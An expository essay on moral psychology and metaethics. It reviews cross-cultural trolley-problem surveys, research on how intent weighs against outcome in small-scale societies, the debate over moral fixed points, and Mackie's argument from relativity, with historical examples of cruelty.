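Much of this research uses the trolley problem, a set of imaginary emergencies in which somebody can save five people, but one other person will die as a result. The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson devised the early versions. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) presented three versions to website visitors in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. In each, an empty boxcar is rolling out of control towards five people, and a man in blue has to decide what to do.

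- Switch. The man can divert the boxcar onto a side track, where it will kill one person.
- Loop. The man can divert the boxcar onto a side track that curves back towards the five. One person is standing on it, and that person's body will stop the boxcar before it comes round.
- Footbridge. The man is on a bridge over the track, beside a large person. If he pushes this person off, the boxcar will hit the body and slow down, and the five will live.

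In Switch, Loop and Footbridge, acting saves five people and kills one. In Switch, the death is a side effect, because the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. In Loop and Footbridge, it is a means, because the boxcar would reach the five if no body were in its way. Footbridge also requires personal force, because the person acting has to push the victim with his own muscles.

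Between June 2017 and March 2019, 70,000 people in 42 countries answered all three questions, in random order and in ten languages. On average across countries, 81% thought the man should act in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the three cases ranked in the same order in every country.

Chance can't explain why all 42 countries ranked the three dilemmas the same way. There are six possible rankings, so even if shared history meant that the countries counted as only nine independent ones, all nine would choose the same ranking by chance about once in 1.7 million tries. But although they came from different countries, many respondents were alike in other ways. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a survey about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college.

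The order also describes countries rather than each person in them. In a country that matched the averages, between 30% and 49% of respondents would approve of flipping the switch and reject pushing the man. At least half would give the same answer to both questions or approve only of pushing the man. People divided almost evenly on Footbridge.

Countries also differed in how many people favoured acting at all. Americans were much more willing to act than Chinese or Japanese respondents. Awad and colleagues warn against treating this as the typical gap between West and East, because the United States is among the most willing Western countries, and China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones. The best predictor they discuss is relational mobility, or how easily people in a society can form new relationships and leave old ones. In the 23 countries with data on it, higher mobility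 went with more willingness to sacrifice one person for five (correlations of 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge).

Their explanation is that people tend to distrust anyone who would sacrifice a life in this way. Someone who can't easily replace his friends would be wise not to say he would do it, and may stop thinking he would. This is plausible, but the evidence for this distrust comes from Western countries, where relational mobility is high. The correlations are even higher among the Asian countries, which drive the result, but there are so few of these countries that the true correlation for Loop could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.98.

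Awad and colleagues conclude that basic cognitive processes explain the common order better than cultural norms do. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, object that this is suggested "without supporting evidence". The criticism is fair, because norms can be universal too. Every society has to control violence among its members, which gives it good reason to treat shoving a man to his death as worse than diverting a vehicle. Forty-two societies could each have arrived at that norm for that reason. But Jiang and Harvey also infer too much when they conclude from differences in level between East and West that cultural norms determine the level. Differences in who answered the survey could produce some of these gaps. For example, one study found Russians less willing to sacrifice than a mixed group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, but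 a larger one found no such difference between Russians and Americans.

Jiang and Harvey's own experiment shows that two groups can rank actions in the same order but differ in how willing they are to act. They asked 94 English and 94 Chinese participants how likely they would be to act, and how many people out of 100 would find the action morally acceptable. Both groups were more willing to flip a switch than to push someone. They also gave similar estimates of what other people would accept, but the Chinese participants were less likely to say they would flip the switch themselves. Jiang and Harvey suggest that the Chinese participants cared more about the people who would disapprove. They admit this is a guess, but it fits Awad and colleagues' account of relational mobility.

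### Separating force from intention

In Footbridge, unlike in Switch, the death is a means and the killing takes personal force. In 2009 the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues separated these two factors by adding cases, including one where the man on the bridge falls through a trapdoor when someone flips a switch. His death is still a means, but nobody pushes him. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated these experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into Western, Southern and Eastern clusters.

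Participants rated how acceptable the sacrifice was on a scale from 1 to 9. Personal force lowered the average rating by 0.59 points in the Western cluster, 0.85 in the Eastern and 1.10 in the Southern. Bago and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios like those introduced earlier. In the Western cluster, the data were about 80 times as probable if personal force matters as if it does not. The ratio was about 190 in the Eastern cluster and 24 million in the Southern. Using the death as a means also lowered ratings in all three clusters.

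Greene's team had found that in the United States, personal force matters more when the death is a means than when it is a side effect. Bago and colleagues found very strong evidence for this interaction in the Western cluster. The Bayes factor was 9.4 in the Southern cluster, just below their threshold of 10, and 0.6 in the Eastern cluster, which slightly favours no interaction.

Bago and colleagues had too few participants to settle whether force and intention interact in the Southern and Eastern clusters. Their plan required 1,800 people per cluster for this test, but they ended up with 690 in the Southern and 323 in the Eastern after excluding 80.6% of everyone they recruited, most often because the person already knew about trolley problems. When they included everyone, they found strong evidence for the interaction in the Eastern cluster as well, but not in a parallel set of dilemmas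 about a speedboat. The separate effects of force and intention are therefore much better established across cultures than their interaction. Bago and colleagues add that their participants were mostly young and educated and had internet access, so "universal" here applies only to people of that sort.

### A grammar for actions

The legal scholar John Mikhail proposed the most literal version of a shared moral computation. In *Universal Moral Grammar* (2007) and later work, he develops John Rawls's comparison between the sense of justice and knowledge of a language, whose rules people follow without being able to state them. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children have too little evidence to work out these rules from scratch, so they must be born with some of the structure. Mikhail makes the same argument about morality. People judge new dilemmas quickly and in similar ways. In a 2007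 study by Marc Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues, most people asked to justify their verdicts on trolley cases could not give a principle that fitted those verdicts.

The descriptions of the dilemmas do not contain the words "means", "side effect" or "battery". Mikhail infers that people supply this information themselves, much as listeners work out the subject and object of a sentence from a stream of sound. His theory breaks the process into roughly these steps.

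1. List the events in order. The man flips a switch, the boxcar turns, it hits one person, and it misses the five.
2. Work out the causes. To kill someone is to do something that causes a death, so the listener traces each death or rescue back to a bodily movement.
3. Mark the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing one is good.
4. Work out the aim. Without evidence to the contrary, the listener assumes that the man wants the good effect. Whatever lies on the causal path between his movement and the good effect is a means, and whatever branches off that path is a side effect.
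5. Recognise offences. Harmful contact with someone who has not consented is battery, and causing a death is homicide.

The result is a tree-shaped diagram of the action, and moral rules apply to the diagram. One rule forbids intentional battery and homicide. Another is a version of the doctrine of double effect, an old principle that also shapes the law of war. It allows harm as a side effect if the good achieved is great enough and there is no less harmful way to achieve it. Under this doctrine, an air force may bomb a weapons factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die, but it may not bomb civilians to frighten their government into surrender.

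In Switch, the path runs from the flipped switch to the turning boxcar to the rescue of the five. The collision with the one person branches off this path, so the battery is a side effect and the rules permit the act. In Footbridge, the path includes two batteries, the push and the collision with the victim. The five survive only because of both, so the rules forbid the push.

Loop is harder for the theory because the collision lies on the path to the rescue. A simple rule against intended battery would therefore forbid flipping the switch, but 72% of Awad and colleagues' respondents approved. Approval drops by 9 percentage points from Switch to Loop, where the death changes from a side effect to a means, and by 21 points from Loop to Footbridge, although the death is a means in both. A defender can reply that Footbridge involves two batteries and Loop only one, or that many people are unsure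 whether the man who flips the switch in Loop intends the death or merely foresees it. Both replies are reasonable, but they require the rule to come in degrees. The evidence for personal force also suggests that the procedure takes account of something besides whether the death is a means or a side effect.

### Learning, emotion and the order of the questions

Mikhail's argument for innate structure depends on the claim that children get too little evidence to learn these distinctions. The philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues challenged claims of this kind in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), arguing that a sensible person can learn a lot from a few examples. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow rule forbids four kinds of deliberate act, and a wider rule forbids those four plus six kinds of accident. If adults enforced the wider rule and scolded children equally often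 for all ten kinds, the probability that five scoldings in a row would all be for deliberate acts would be 0.4^5, or about 1%. A child who has heard only such scoldings can therefore reasonably infer the narrow rule, even if nobody has said that accidents are excused.

The child still needs some innate equipment, because it must already be able to tell deliberate incidents from accidents. But that ability may not be specifically moral. Fiery Cushman and Liane Young argued in 2011 that the patterns in people's moral judgments come from the way they think about causes and intentions in general. If so, humans might share a way of understanding actions without sharing the rules they use to judge those actions.

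The evidence from young children fits either account. In *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, three- and four-year-olds watched puppet shows and based their judgments about niceness and punishment on what the puppets had intended. Children that age have already heard many scoldings and excuses, so they may have learned from them to consider intentions. Only the learning account predicts that children whose elders punish accidents will grow up to judge accidents harshly.

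In Greene's explanation of Footbridge, the thought of pushing somebody sets off a quick emotional reaction, while the thought of flipping a switch leaves people calm enough to count lives. Personal force lowered ratings in every cluster of countries, which fits this explanation well. But intention also lowered ratings when the victim fell through a trapdoor and nobody touched him, so an emotional reaction to pushing can't be the whole explanation.

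Jiang and Harvey tested a related idea by varying the severity of the harm. Half of their dilemmas involved deaths and half involved severe injuries with no lasting consequences. Severity made no difference in either country, although deaths might be expected to arouse more emotion and so make people more reluctant to act. In an earlier study they cite, people thought it more right to flip the switch than to push, whether the victim would die, lose a limb, break bones or be bruised. Mikhail's theory predicts this, because battery and homicide are both forbidden and the diagram of the action stays the same. Greene's theory makes no clear prediction, since the alarm might respond to the shove and not to the injury. The result therefore supports Mikhail's theory but is only weak evidence against Greene's. Psychopaths, who tend to have weaker emotional reactions, offer another test of the emotion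 account.

Order effects are a problem for anyone who compares moral judgment to a fixed set of rules, because such rules should give the same verdict on a case whatever came before it. People who have just refused to push the man are less willing to flip the switch than people who consider Switch first, and the order affects even professional philosophers. Mikhail can borrow the distinction linguists make between what speakers know and how they perform on a given occasion. People stumble over "The horse raced past the barn fell", for example, but can see that it is grammatical once somebody explains it. The reply is legitimate, but a theorist who may attribute any awkward verdict to performance needs some independent way of telling which verdicts show the rules. Awad and colleagues showed the three dilemmas in random order, so order effects can't have produced the ranking they found.

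### Maya and Yali villagers

Small-scale societies test universality better than internet surveys do, because their members have had less contact with the schools, laws and films of industrial countries. In 2010 Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser presented moral dilemmas to rural Maya in southern Mexico in their own language, Tseltal. Like people elsewhere, the villagers judged harm worse when it was a means than when it was a side effect. But they did not judge harmful actions worse than harmful omissions, such as standing by while someone dies. Most Western participants do, and so did a group of Maya who were less rural and had more schooling. Follow-up questions suggested that the villagers understood the cases and knew that actions cause harm more directly than omissions do.

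This result is hard to reconcile with a theory that people inherit all moral distinctions together. It fits the idea that some distinctions are widespread and others depend on upbringing. Maya with more schooling made judgments like those of people in industrial countries, but researchers can't tell whether schooling, town life or something else made the difference.

*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study of people in the remote Yalimo valley in Papua, Indonesia, who were less willing than Canadians to sacrifice one person to save more people. The researchers replaced the trolley, which the Yali have no reason to know about, with a falling tree. The Yali may still rank the dilemmas in the common order, because the study is evidence only about how willing they are to make the sacrifice.

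Not all small-scale societies respond like the Yali. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice among a horticultural population in Nicaragua. Close-knit communities that grow their own food can therefore differ widely in how much they accept sacrifice, which is hard to explain by the size of a society alone. Acceptance also changes over time, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Awad and colleagues cite evidence that acceptance of Footbridge-like sacrifices has risen steadily over several decades, reaching between 45% and 60% among people born after 1990.

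### Accidents in ten societies

Many philosophers and psychologists have assumed that people everywhere blame someone less for harm done by accident. *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Himba herders in Namibia and the people of Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

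Each participant heard stories about someone who hit another person, poisoned a water supply, took another person's bag or ate a forbidden food. In some stories, the character acted on purpose or had a motive. In others, he acted by accident, such as by taking a bag that looked like his own, or had a reason not to do it. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment the character deserved and how much his reputation would suffer.

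Across all ten societies, intent or motive multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by about five. The multiplier was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for eating forbidden food. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and there was no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa. In some places, people thought a man who had poisoned the water by mistake was nearly as bad as one who had done it deliberately.

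The statistical model behind these results also estimates how much the effect of intent varies between societies. On a logarithmic scale its average is 1.62, with a standard deviation of 0.51. If societies follow a bell curve, the middle 95% of them would have multipliers between

e^(1.62 − 1.96 × 0.51) ≈ 1.9 and e^(1.62 + 1.96 × 0.51) ≈ 13.7

This range is rough because it comes from only ten societies, but it suggests that societies differ greatly in how much intent matters, and that nearly all of them judge an act to be worse when it is intentional. The evidence that intent makes no difference in a particular society is weaker than it looks, because only about eight people per society judged each combination of offence and description.

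Barrett and colleagues asked about excuses for hitting someone. Every society accepted self-defence as an excuse, and also necessity, as when a man hits someone who is blocking the way to a bucket of water during a fire. Insanity and honest mistakes excused a great deal in Los Angeles but nothing on Yasawa. No society excused a man for hitting a weak person in the sincere belief, which his neighbours did not share, that toughening people up this way was praiseworthy. Barrett and colleagues suggest that some weak form of moral objectivism may be close to universal. That would fit Yudkowsky's picture of people who disagree but think they are asking the same question, though a single example about a beating is weak evidence for it.

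The anthropologist Dan Sperber criticised the study in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* (2016), a post on the blog Cognition and Culture. He doubted that ideas like "bad person" and "on purpose" are similar enough across cultures for researchers to compare the answers numerically. He also noticed that the Yasawans had judged all four offences equally mildly, and he suspected that they had simply thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story takes place among strangers, whereas nearly all Yasawans know one another and consider it more acceptable to steal from a tourist resort than from a fellow villager.

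Clark Barrett replied that some or even all of the variation might come from people interpreting the stories differently, and that finding out would take years of further work. But the Yasawans judged the man who hit in self-defence or out of necessity less harshly than the others, so they did not always point to the middle, and at least some of their answers reflect what they thought of the case.

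### Rules against guessing at other minds

Yasawa is in a region where many peoples hold that nobody can know what is in another person's mind, or that it is improper to speculate about it. Anthropologists call this opacity of mind. Aiyana Willard, who has studied its effects in Fiji, told Medical Xpress in *An accident?* (2019) that the belief also occurs in parts of Central America and the Arctic. She explained that people who hold it should judge actions by their outcomes, because they can never be certain of the intent.

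McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing outcome vs. intent across societies*, tested this by comparing indigenous iTaukei Fijians on Yasawa with Indo-Fijians, who do not hold opacity beliefs, and with North Americans. The two Fijian groups live under the same government and laws, so these can't explain a difference between them. Participants judged intentional harms, accidents and failed attempts to do harm. The iTaukei gave more weight to outcomes than either other group, and judged accidents more harshly.

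The researchers also prompted some participants to focus on the characters' thoughts and others on their actions. The prompt about thoughts affected the iTaukei most, which suggests that they can take intentions into account but do not do so by default. Other psychologists have often failed to replicate the effects of such prompts, so this part of the study needs repeating too.

Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, argue against sorting whole societies into those that care about intentions and those that do not. Americans ignore intentions in some cases. The owner of a wild animal is liable for the injuries it causes however careful he was, and American adults with no legal training disregard intent when they judge someone who broke a speed limit. People in Madagascar think that incest brings failed crops and dead children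 whether or not the couple knew they were related, but they distinguish sharply between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and breaking it on purpose. The Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea insist that only God can know a person's reasons, but in legal disputes they use this principle to warn one another that people lie about their intentions. They also talk to their children about deceit more often than North Americans do.

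Barrett and Saxe make a strong case that no known society disregards intentions altogether, but they overstate what the ten-society data show. They argue that context matters much more than culture, because the offences varied in severity from one society to another about twice as much as the effect of intent did. But the larger figure measures only how harshly each society judges theft compared with, say, poisoning, regardless of intent. The relevant figures are how much the effect of intent varied across offences (0.25) and across societies (0.26), and they are almost equal.

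They also rely on the fact that every society accepted self-defence and necessity as excuses. A bystander can recognise these without guessing at anyone's thoughts, because an attacker's knife or a fire is visible and a mistaken belief is not. The Yasawans accepted these two excuses but rejected those that depended on what someone believed, as one would expect of people who follow a norm of opacity.

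### One computation or several

People who excuse accidents and people who punish them may be applying the same procedure to different inputs, like the two societies that disagreed about polygamy. Barrett and Saxe point out that people who depend on scarce water may consider it reckless to put anything into a shared supply. They would then blame the accidental poisoner for carelessness, and someone from Los Angeles who had to live on that water might come to agree. Kupfer and colleagues (2026) generalise this idea in *Mental states*. They propose that people consider a wrongdoer's state of mind when the likely benefits, such as a more accurate judgement, outweigh the mental effort and social risk, so everyone follows the same procedure but reaches different results in different circumstances.

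Opacity of mind is harder to classify. If iTaukei Fijians think only that nobody can know what another person intended, they disagree with Americans about a fact, and idealisation would remove the disagreement by supplying the missing knowledge. God would presumably have that knowledge, but when researchers asked how God would judge such cases, iTaukei Fijians expected God, too, to emphasise outcomes, while Indo-Fijians and North Americans expected God to emphasise intent. So the disagreement does not seem to be entirely about what humans can know.

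The differences in the trolley data may lie in the procedure's settings. Suppose that people approve of a sacrifice when the following score is above zero:

score = benefit − m − f − c

Here m is a penalty that applies if the death is a means, f is a penalty for personal force, and c is a general reluctance to interfere. The table shows the scores of people who differ only in c, using invented values of 10 for the benefit, 2 for m and 4 for f.

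| Reluctance (c) | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| 11 | −1 | −3 | −7 |

All three people rank the dilemmas in the same order, as all 42 countries did, but one approves of every sacrifice, another approves of all but Footbridge, and the third rejects them all. They could be running the same program with different settings. If they keep those settings, they will go on disagreeing about whether to push, so the shared-computation thesis holds only if the settings move closer together as people learn more and reflect. Real differences probably go beyond c, because the gap between Loop and Footbridge also varied between countries, whereas the gap between Switch and Loop was fairly uniform.

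Whether reflection would make the settings converge depends on why they differ. If people in places with low relational mobility are reluctant because they fear for their reputations, some might drop the reluctance once they understood its source. That would be idealisation through self-knowledge, as in the example of the campaigner against green shoes. But Jiang and Harvey cite a study in which Chinese participants' most common reason for leaving the switch alone was that they had no right to intervene. This is a moral reason, and better information about trolleys or about oneself does not obviously refute it.

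Mikhail uses a comparison with language to support a common structure, but the comparison gives no reason to expect convergence here. Human languages may all share one plan, but Japanese puts the verb at the end of the sentence and English usually puts it in the middle, and thinking longer would not lead speakers of either language to adopt the other's word order. If moral settings are like that, the shared-computation thesis could be false even if Mikhail is right about universal moral grammar. None of the large cross-cultural surveys tested this, because they recorded people's first verdicts and did not ask them to consider opposing arguments and judge again.

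## Cruelty for its own sake

Philosophers who want an example of wrongdoing that nobody will dispute usually choose torturing someone merely for fun. *Human beings and the other animals* treats setting a cat on fire as a prank and torturing infants as standard examples, useful because readers won't be distracted from the point by arguing about them. If humans share a moral computation, nearly everyone should judge these acts wrong. But people might also agree because the description already implies that the act is wrong, or because the case is so extreme that they would condemn it even if they made moral judgments in very different ways.

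### Moral fixed points

The philosophers Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, argue that certain moral claims are true because of the concepts they contain. Both are robust moral realists. Their ten examples include these:

- It is wrong to torture people just because they have inconvenienced you.
- It is wrong to humiliate people simply for pleasure.
- It is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation.
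- There is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and costs very little.

In these claims, "wrong" means pro tanto wrong, so the cruelty counts against the act but something else might outweigh it. The claims also apply only to beings like us in a world like ours. If people came back to life shortly after being killed, killing for sport might not be even pro tanto wrong.

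On their account, "x is F" is a conceptual truth if the essence of the concept F requires that whatever falls under x must also fall under F. So "wrong" is the concept it is partly because it covers killing for recreation. They take concepts to be abstract objects that exist whether or not anyone uses them, so people can make mistakes about concepts they use every day. Before 1963, for instance, it was far from obvious that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge.

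Cuneo and Shafer-Landau name four signs of a conceptual truth. It is necessarily true if true at all, it helps distinguish a subject from others (here morality from prudence or taste), denying it bewilders people who understand it, and they can know it just by thinking about it. To illustrate the bewilderment, they quote Sharon Street, a critic of realism, who finds it "almost crazy" to deny that slaughtering a baby in front of her captive mother is wrong.

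Someone who denies a fixed point has what they call a conceptual deficiency. He may lack the concept of wrongness, or fail to see that it applies to some of the clearest cases or to an out-group, such as a defeated enemy. Or he may grasp the concept but refuse to accept what follows from it, perhaps because a clever argument has persuaded him that nothing is wrong. (Someone who accepts the rule but is unmoved by it is a different case.) They likewise say that Nietzsche, who sometimes celebrated the humiliation of the weak, was either using "good" in a nonmoral sense or making a conceptual error.

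So fully competent people can't disagree about the fixed points. This protects moral realism from one argument, but it also makes agreement among the competent useless as evidence about human psychology. Suppose 970 people out of 1,000 condemn torture for fun. If we dismiss the other 30 as incompetent because of their answer, agreement rises to 100%. But it would also have been 100% if only 400 had condemned it. This result is equally likely under every hypothesis about human minds, so the likelihood ratio is 1. To learn anything about a shared moral computation, we have to count the dissenters.

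### Do dissenters lack the concept?

Some of the dissenters are philosophers. Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie, hold that people who make moral claims are trying to describe moral facts, but that no such facts exist, so nothing is wrong, including torture. Ingram (2015), in *The Moral Fixed Points*, argues that error theorists understand moral concepts. They agree with realists like Cuneo and Shafer-Landau about what "wrong" means but disagree about whether moral facts exist.

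Cuneo and Shafer-Landau reply that error theorists reject an extremely evident claim on the basis of a highly controversial one. Ingram answers that philosophers in other fields do the same when they deny that time is real or that people have free will. An error theorist may have started with the usual moral intuitions, tried one theory after another to vindicate them, and given up only when every theory failed.

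Kyriacou (2017), in *Moral Fixed Points and Conceptual Deficiency*, defends a weaker version of the charge that error theorists are conceptually deficient. He suggests that they intuitively grasp that torture for fun is wrong, but resist the thought on reflection because they are attached to parsimonious theories. He may be right about their psychology, but he concedes most of Ingram's point, because people who apply "wrong" to the same cases as everyone else have the concept, whatever their theory about it.

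Kyriacou also complains that Ingram doesn't explain the four signs of conceptual truth. *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* (Evers and Streumer 2016) had already sketched an explanation. A Christian may think that no faith counts as Christianity unless it teaches that God rewards benevolence. Even then, it is at most a conceptual truth that if God rewards anything, he rewards benevolence, because no concept can guarantee that God exists. Similarly, the concept of wrongness guarantees at most that if anything is wrong, killing for recreation is. Error theorists can accept that conditional, and they can explain the bewilderment by the fact that their theory is emotionally hard to accept.

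"Unmarried men are bachelors" is true without any such "if", because being a bachelor requires nothing beyond being an unmarried man. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could say that wrongness, too, requires nothing beyond the ordinary features of the act. Evers and Streumer then imagine an anti-moralist with a rival concept, "wrong-anti", which guides his conduct and blame just as "wrong" guides ours. For him, it is a conceptual truth that stopping someone from killing for recreation is wrong-anti. If our concepts are enough to make our claim true, his concepts seem enough to make his claim true, and nothing in the world supports our concepts over his.

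Yudkowsky could accept this result, since he already says that a paperclip maximiser computes something other than what is right. But then we can't learn how many humans have the concept by analysing it. Swinburne (2024), in *How to Define ‘Moral Realism’*, leaves the same question open, because he counts a system of principles as moral only if it includes almost all of certain fixed points. All moralities then largely agree about the fixed points, but we would still have to find out which people have a morality. Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2024), in *The Moral Universe*, still defend substantive moral truths of this conceptual kind.

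### Taking the verdict out of the words

People agree much more readily that "murder is wrong," because "murder" already means wrongful killing. Even two people who disagree about every actual killing will accept it. This is the triviality objection to evidence from moral slogans. The way to answer it is to restate the slogan in words that describe the act without judging it, and then see how many people still agree.

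| Slogan | Neutral wording | Agreement after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Murder is wrong | It is wrong to kill a human being deliberately | Breaks down over war, execution, self-defence and assisted dying |
| Theft is wrong | It is wrong to take what someone else holds without permission | Breaks down over taxes, conquest and raids on enemies |
| Torture for fun is wrong | It is wrong to cause someone severe pain against their will only because one enjoys it | Largely survives |

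The claim about torture holds up best because the words "pain", "will" and "enjoys" don't imply a moral judgment. Someone could understand every word and still think that the torturer's pleasure justifies the torture, so people who reject that view agree about more than the meanings of words.

People who agree that it is wrong to torture someone only for pleasure agree about very little, because "only" excludes the reasons torturers normally give, such as punishing a crime, extracting a secret or frightening an enemy. They share only the view that severe pain counts against an act and that the torturer's enjoyment does not make up for it. A person's moral computation could include both points and still permit a great deal of torture. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's pro tanto version requires even less, since a man could agree that the humiliation of his servants is a reason not to amuse himself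 this way and then conclude that his amusement matters more.

Some of their other fixed points contain words that people can interpret to suit themselves. They say that one should act justly if doing so requires no sacrifice, but people disagree about what is just. They condemn killing many innocent people to satisfy a mild desire, but a persecutor will say that his victims are guilty. They also condemn imposing severe burdens on people simply because of their appearance. Defenders of racial discrimination could accept this, because they usually claimed to be responding to a difference in character or ability. People can also interpret "fellow person" to suit themselves, since the phrase does not specify who counts as a fellow.

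### The arena and the scaffold

When a society seems to break a rule we thought was universal, its members may have rejected the rule. Or they may have accepted it but held different beliefs about the facts, thought the act was justified, or thought the rule didn't protect the victim.

For centuries, Romans filled amphitheatres to watch gladiators fight and wild animals kill convicts. They knew the victims felt pain, so a mistake about this can't explain the practice. But they offered justifications. In one of his letters, the philosopher Seneca imagines a spectator at the midday executions protesting that the victim was a robber and a killer. Seneca answers that the man may have deserved to die, but asks what the spectator did to deserve having to watch. Cicero reported that some people found gladiatorial shows cruel, and he thought fights between condemned criminals had once been excellent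 training in facing pain and death.

These excuses suggest that Romans accepted some rule against killing people for amusement, since nobody needs an excuse for breaking a rule they do not recognise. But the excuses explain only why the victims had to suffer, not why the crowd was entitled to enjoy it. The crowd probably felt entitled because the rule did not cover many of the victims, who were slaves, prisoners of war or convicts and had lost the protections of a citizen or never had them. The boundary of moral concern did not always fall between humans and animals. When Pompey had elephants killed at his games in 55 BC, Cicero wrote that the crowd pitied them and felt that they had some fellowship with humans. However, the evidence comes from educated authors, and ordinary spectators may have felt no need for a justification.

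Public torture in eighteenth-century France is a clearer example of people justifying cruelty. In 1757 Robert-François Damiens wounded Louis XV with a knife. Executioners in Paris tore his flesh with red-hot pincers, poured molten lead into the wounds and used horses to pull him apart, while a large crowd watched. Damiens was a subject of the king and a Christian, and priests attended him, so he was still part of the community. His judges could have condemned torture for fun without contradicting themselves, because they thought that an attack on the king deserved this punishment and that seeing it would deter others.

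Evidence could correct the belief about deterrence. Cesare Beccaria, an Italian reformer, argued in 1764 that the certainty of punishment deters crime better than its cruelty does. Evidence for this claim should have changed the mind of a judge who cared only about deterrence, but not necessarily that of a judge who thought Damiens deserved to suffer.

The difference between correctable beliefs and lasting values also matters for scope. If people exclude foreigners because they think foreigners feel less pain, they should stop once they learn that this is false. But if they know that foreigners suffer just as much and exclude them for being foreign, the exclusion is part of their moral computation, and learning more facts won't remove it. The widening of scope to include enslaved people is the most important historical test of which kind of exclusion is more common.

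Cuneo and Shafer-Landau face a dilemma. They say, without citing cross-cultural data, that the fixed points have been endorsed almost universally across times and cultures. That is believable if "fellow person" can mean a fellow member of one's own group. But they also say that people who exempt conquered enemies have a confused grasp of wrongness. If the rule protects everyone, a great many societies were confused about wrongness, and the rule was far from universally endorsed.

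### Mackie's argument from relativity

Mackie drew a sceptical conclusion from differences like these. His argument from relativity, published in 1977, begins with the variation in moral codes between societies, periods and groups within one society. He did not think variation alone disproves moral facts, since scientists disagree too. But he argued that scientists disagree because their evidence is inadequate, while moral codes vary because they reflect different ways of life. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously. He found it much less plausible that they first perceived its value, or that polygamous societies perceive the same value badly. On this view, a Roman who had gone to the games since boyhood would approve of them for a similar reason.

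The usual reply is that people share general principles and apply them to different circumstances, as with the two societies that disagreed about polygamy. The same reply can explain public torture. Suppose that an old regime and a modern state both want penalties just severe enough to deter robbery, and that robbers multiply the severity of a penalty by their chance of suffering it. If the modern state catches 90% of robbers, a penalty of severity 10 has an expected severity of 9. If the old regime catches only 10%, it needs a penalty of severity 90 to match that. The numbers are invented, and Beccaria would have disputed the model, but the example shows how the same principle could lead one state to fine robbers and another to torture them in public.

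Mackie accepted that shared principles can produce different rules in this way, but he replied that the particular rules would then be right only because of circumstances, and that quite different acts would have been right in other circumstances. More importantly, he denied that people treat only general principles, such as promoting everyone's happiness, as basic. He argued that people often judge something good or bad because it provokes an immediate response in them, and that the same thing may provoke a very different response in others, with no way to settle who is right.

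This answer is convincing for disputes about sex, honour or purity, where people often feel strongly before they can name a principle. It is weaker for cruelty, because revulsion at torture for fun seems to be among the most widely shared responses. But Mackie's explanation can account for that too. People can't live together if they torture one another for fun, so any lasting society will teach its members not to. A society has less need to protect outsiders. His hypothesis therefore predicts that nearly all people will condemn such cruelty towards members of their own group but will differ about cruelty towards outsiders, which roughly fits the Roman evidence.

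According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the claim that moral codes reflect ways of life is compatible with moral facts and with their absence. But it could indirectly weaken the case for moral realism by explaining moral agreement and disagreement without moral facts. It is also an alternative to explaining the agreement by a shared moral computation.

### Hopi children and captured birds

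Showing that shared principles can't explain all moral differences requires finding two groups that agree about the facts of a case and still judge it differently. The philosopher Richard Brandt, who published a book on Hopi ethics in 1954, thought he had found such a disagreement between the Hopi of Arizona and white Americans. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Adults did not object. Brandt looked for a belief that would explain their tolerance, such as a belief that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death, and found none. He concluded that the two groups differed in a basic moral attitude.

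The children wanted to play, and the birds' suffering was a side effect they did not necessarily want, so this is not clearly a case of cruelty for its own sake. The Hopi adults do not seem to have offered a justification, and the most natural interpretation is that they largely excluded birds from the rule. If Brandt was right that this exclusion did not rest on a factual belief, it was part of their moral computation, and the case is a bigger problem for the shared-computation thesis than the arena games or public executions.

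But the comparison with white Americans makes the Americans look better than they were. An angler who plays a trout on a line for sport does something similar to a child with a bird on a string, and few Americans in the 1950s objected to angling. According to *Human beings and the other animals*, people have traditionally accepted almost any reason for hurting or killing animals except malicious enjoyment. Even that exception has not always held, since crowds in early modern Paris watched cats burn at midsummer bonfires. Brandt may therefore have found two groups that both protected some animals and neglected others but drew the line in different places, which is a smaller disagreement than one over whether cruelty matters.

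Michele Moody-Adams criticised Brandt's conclusion in 1997, doubting that an observer could establish that two groups were judging the same act, because people may understand outwardly identical behaviour differently. Brandt saw torment, for example, where a Hopi parent may have seen a child being clumsy with a pet. Her doubt is reasonable, but it also applies to evidence of agreement. If we can't be sure that the Hopi and white Americans disagree about the same act, we can't be sure that two societies that condemn cruelty are condemning the same thing.

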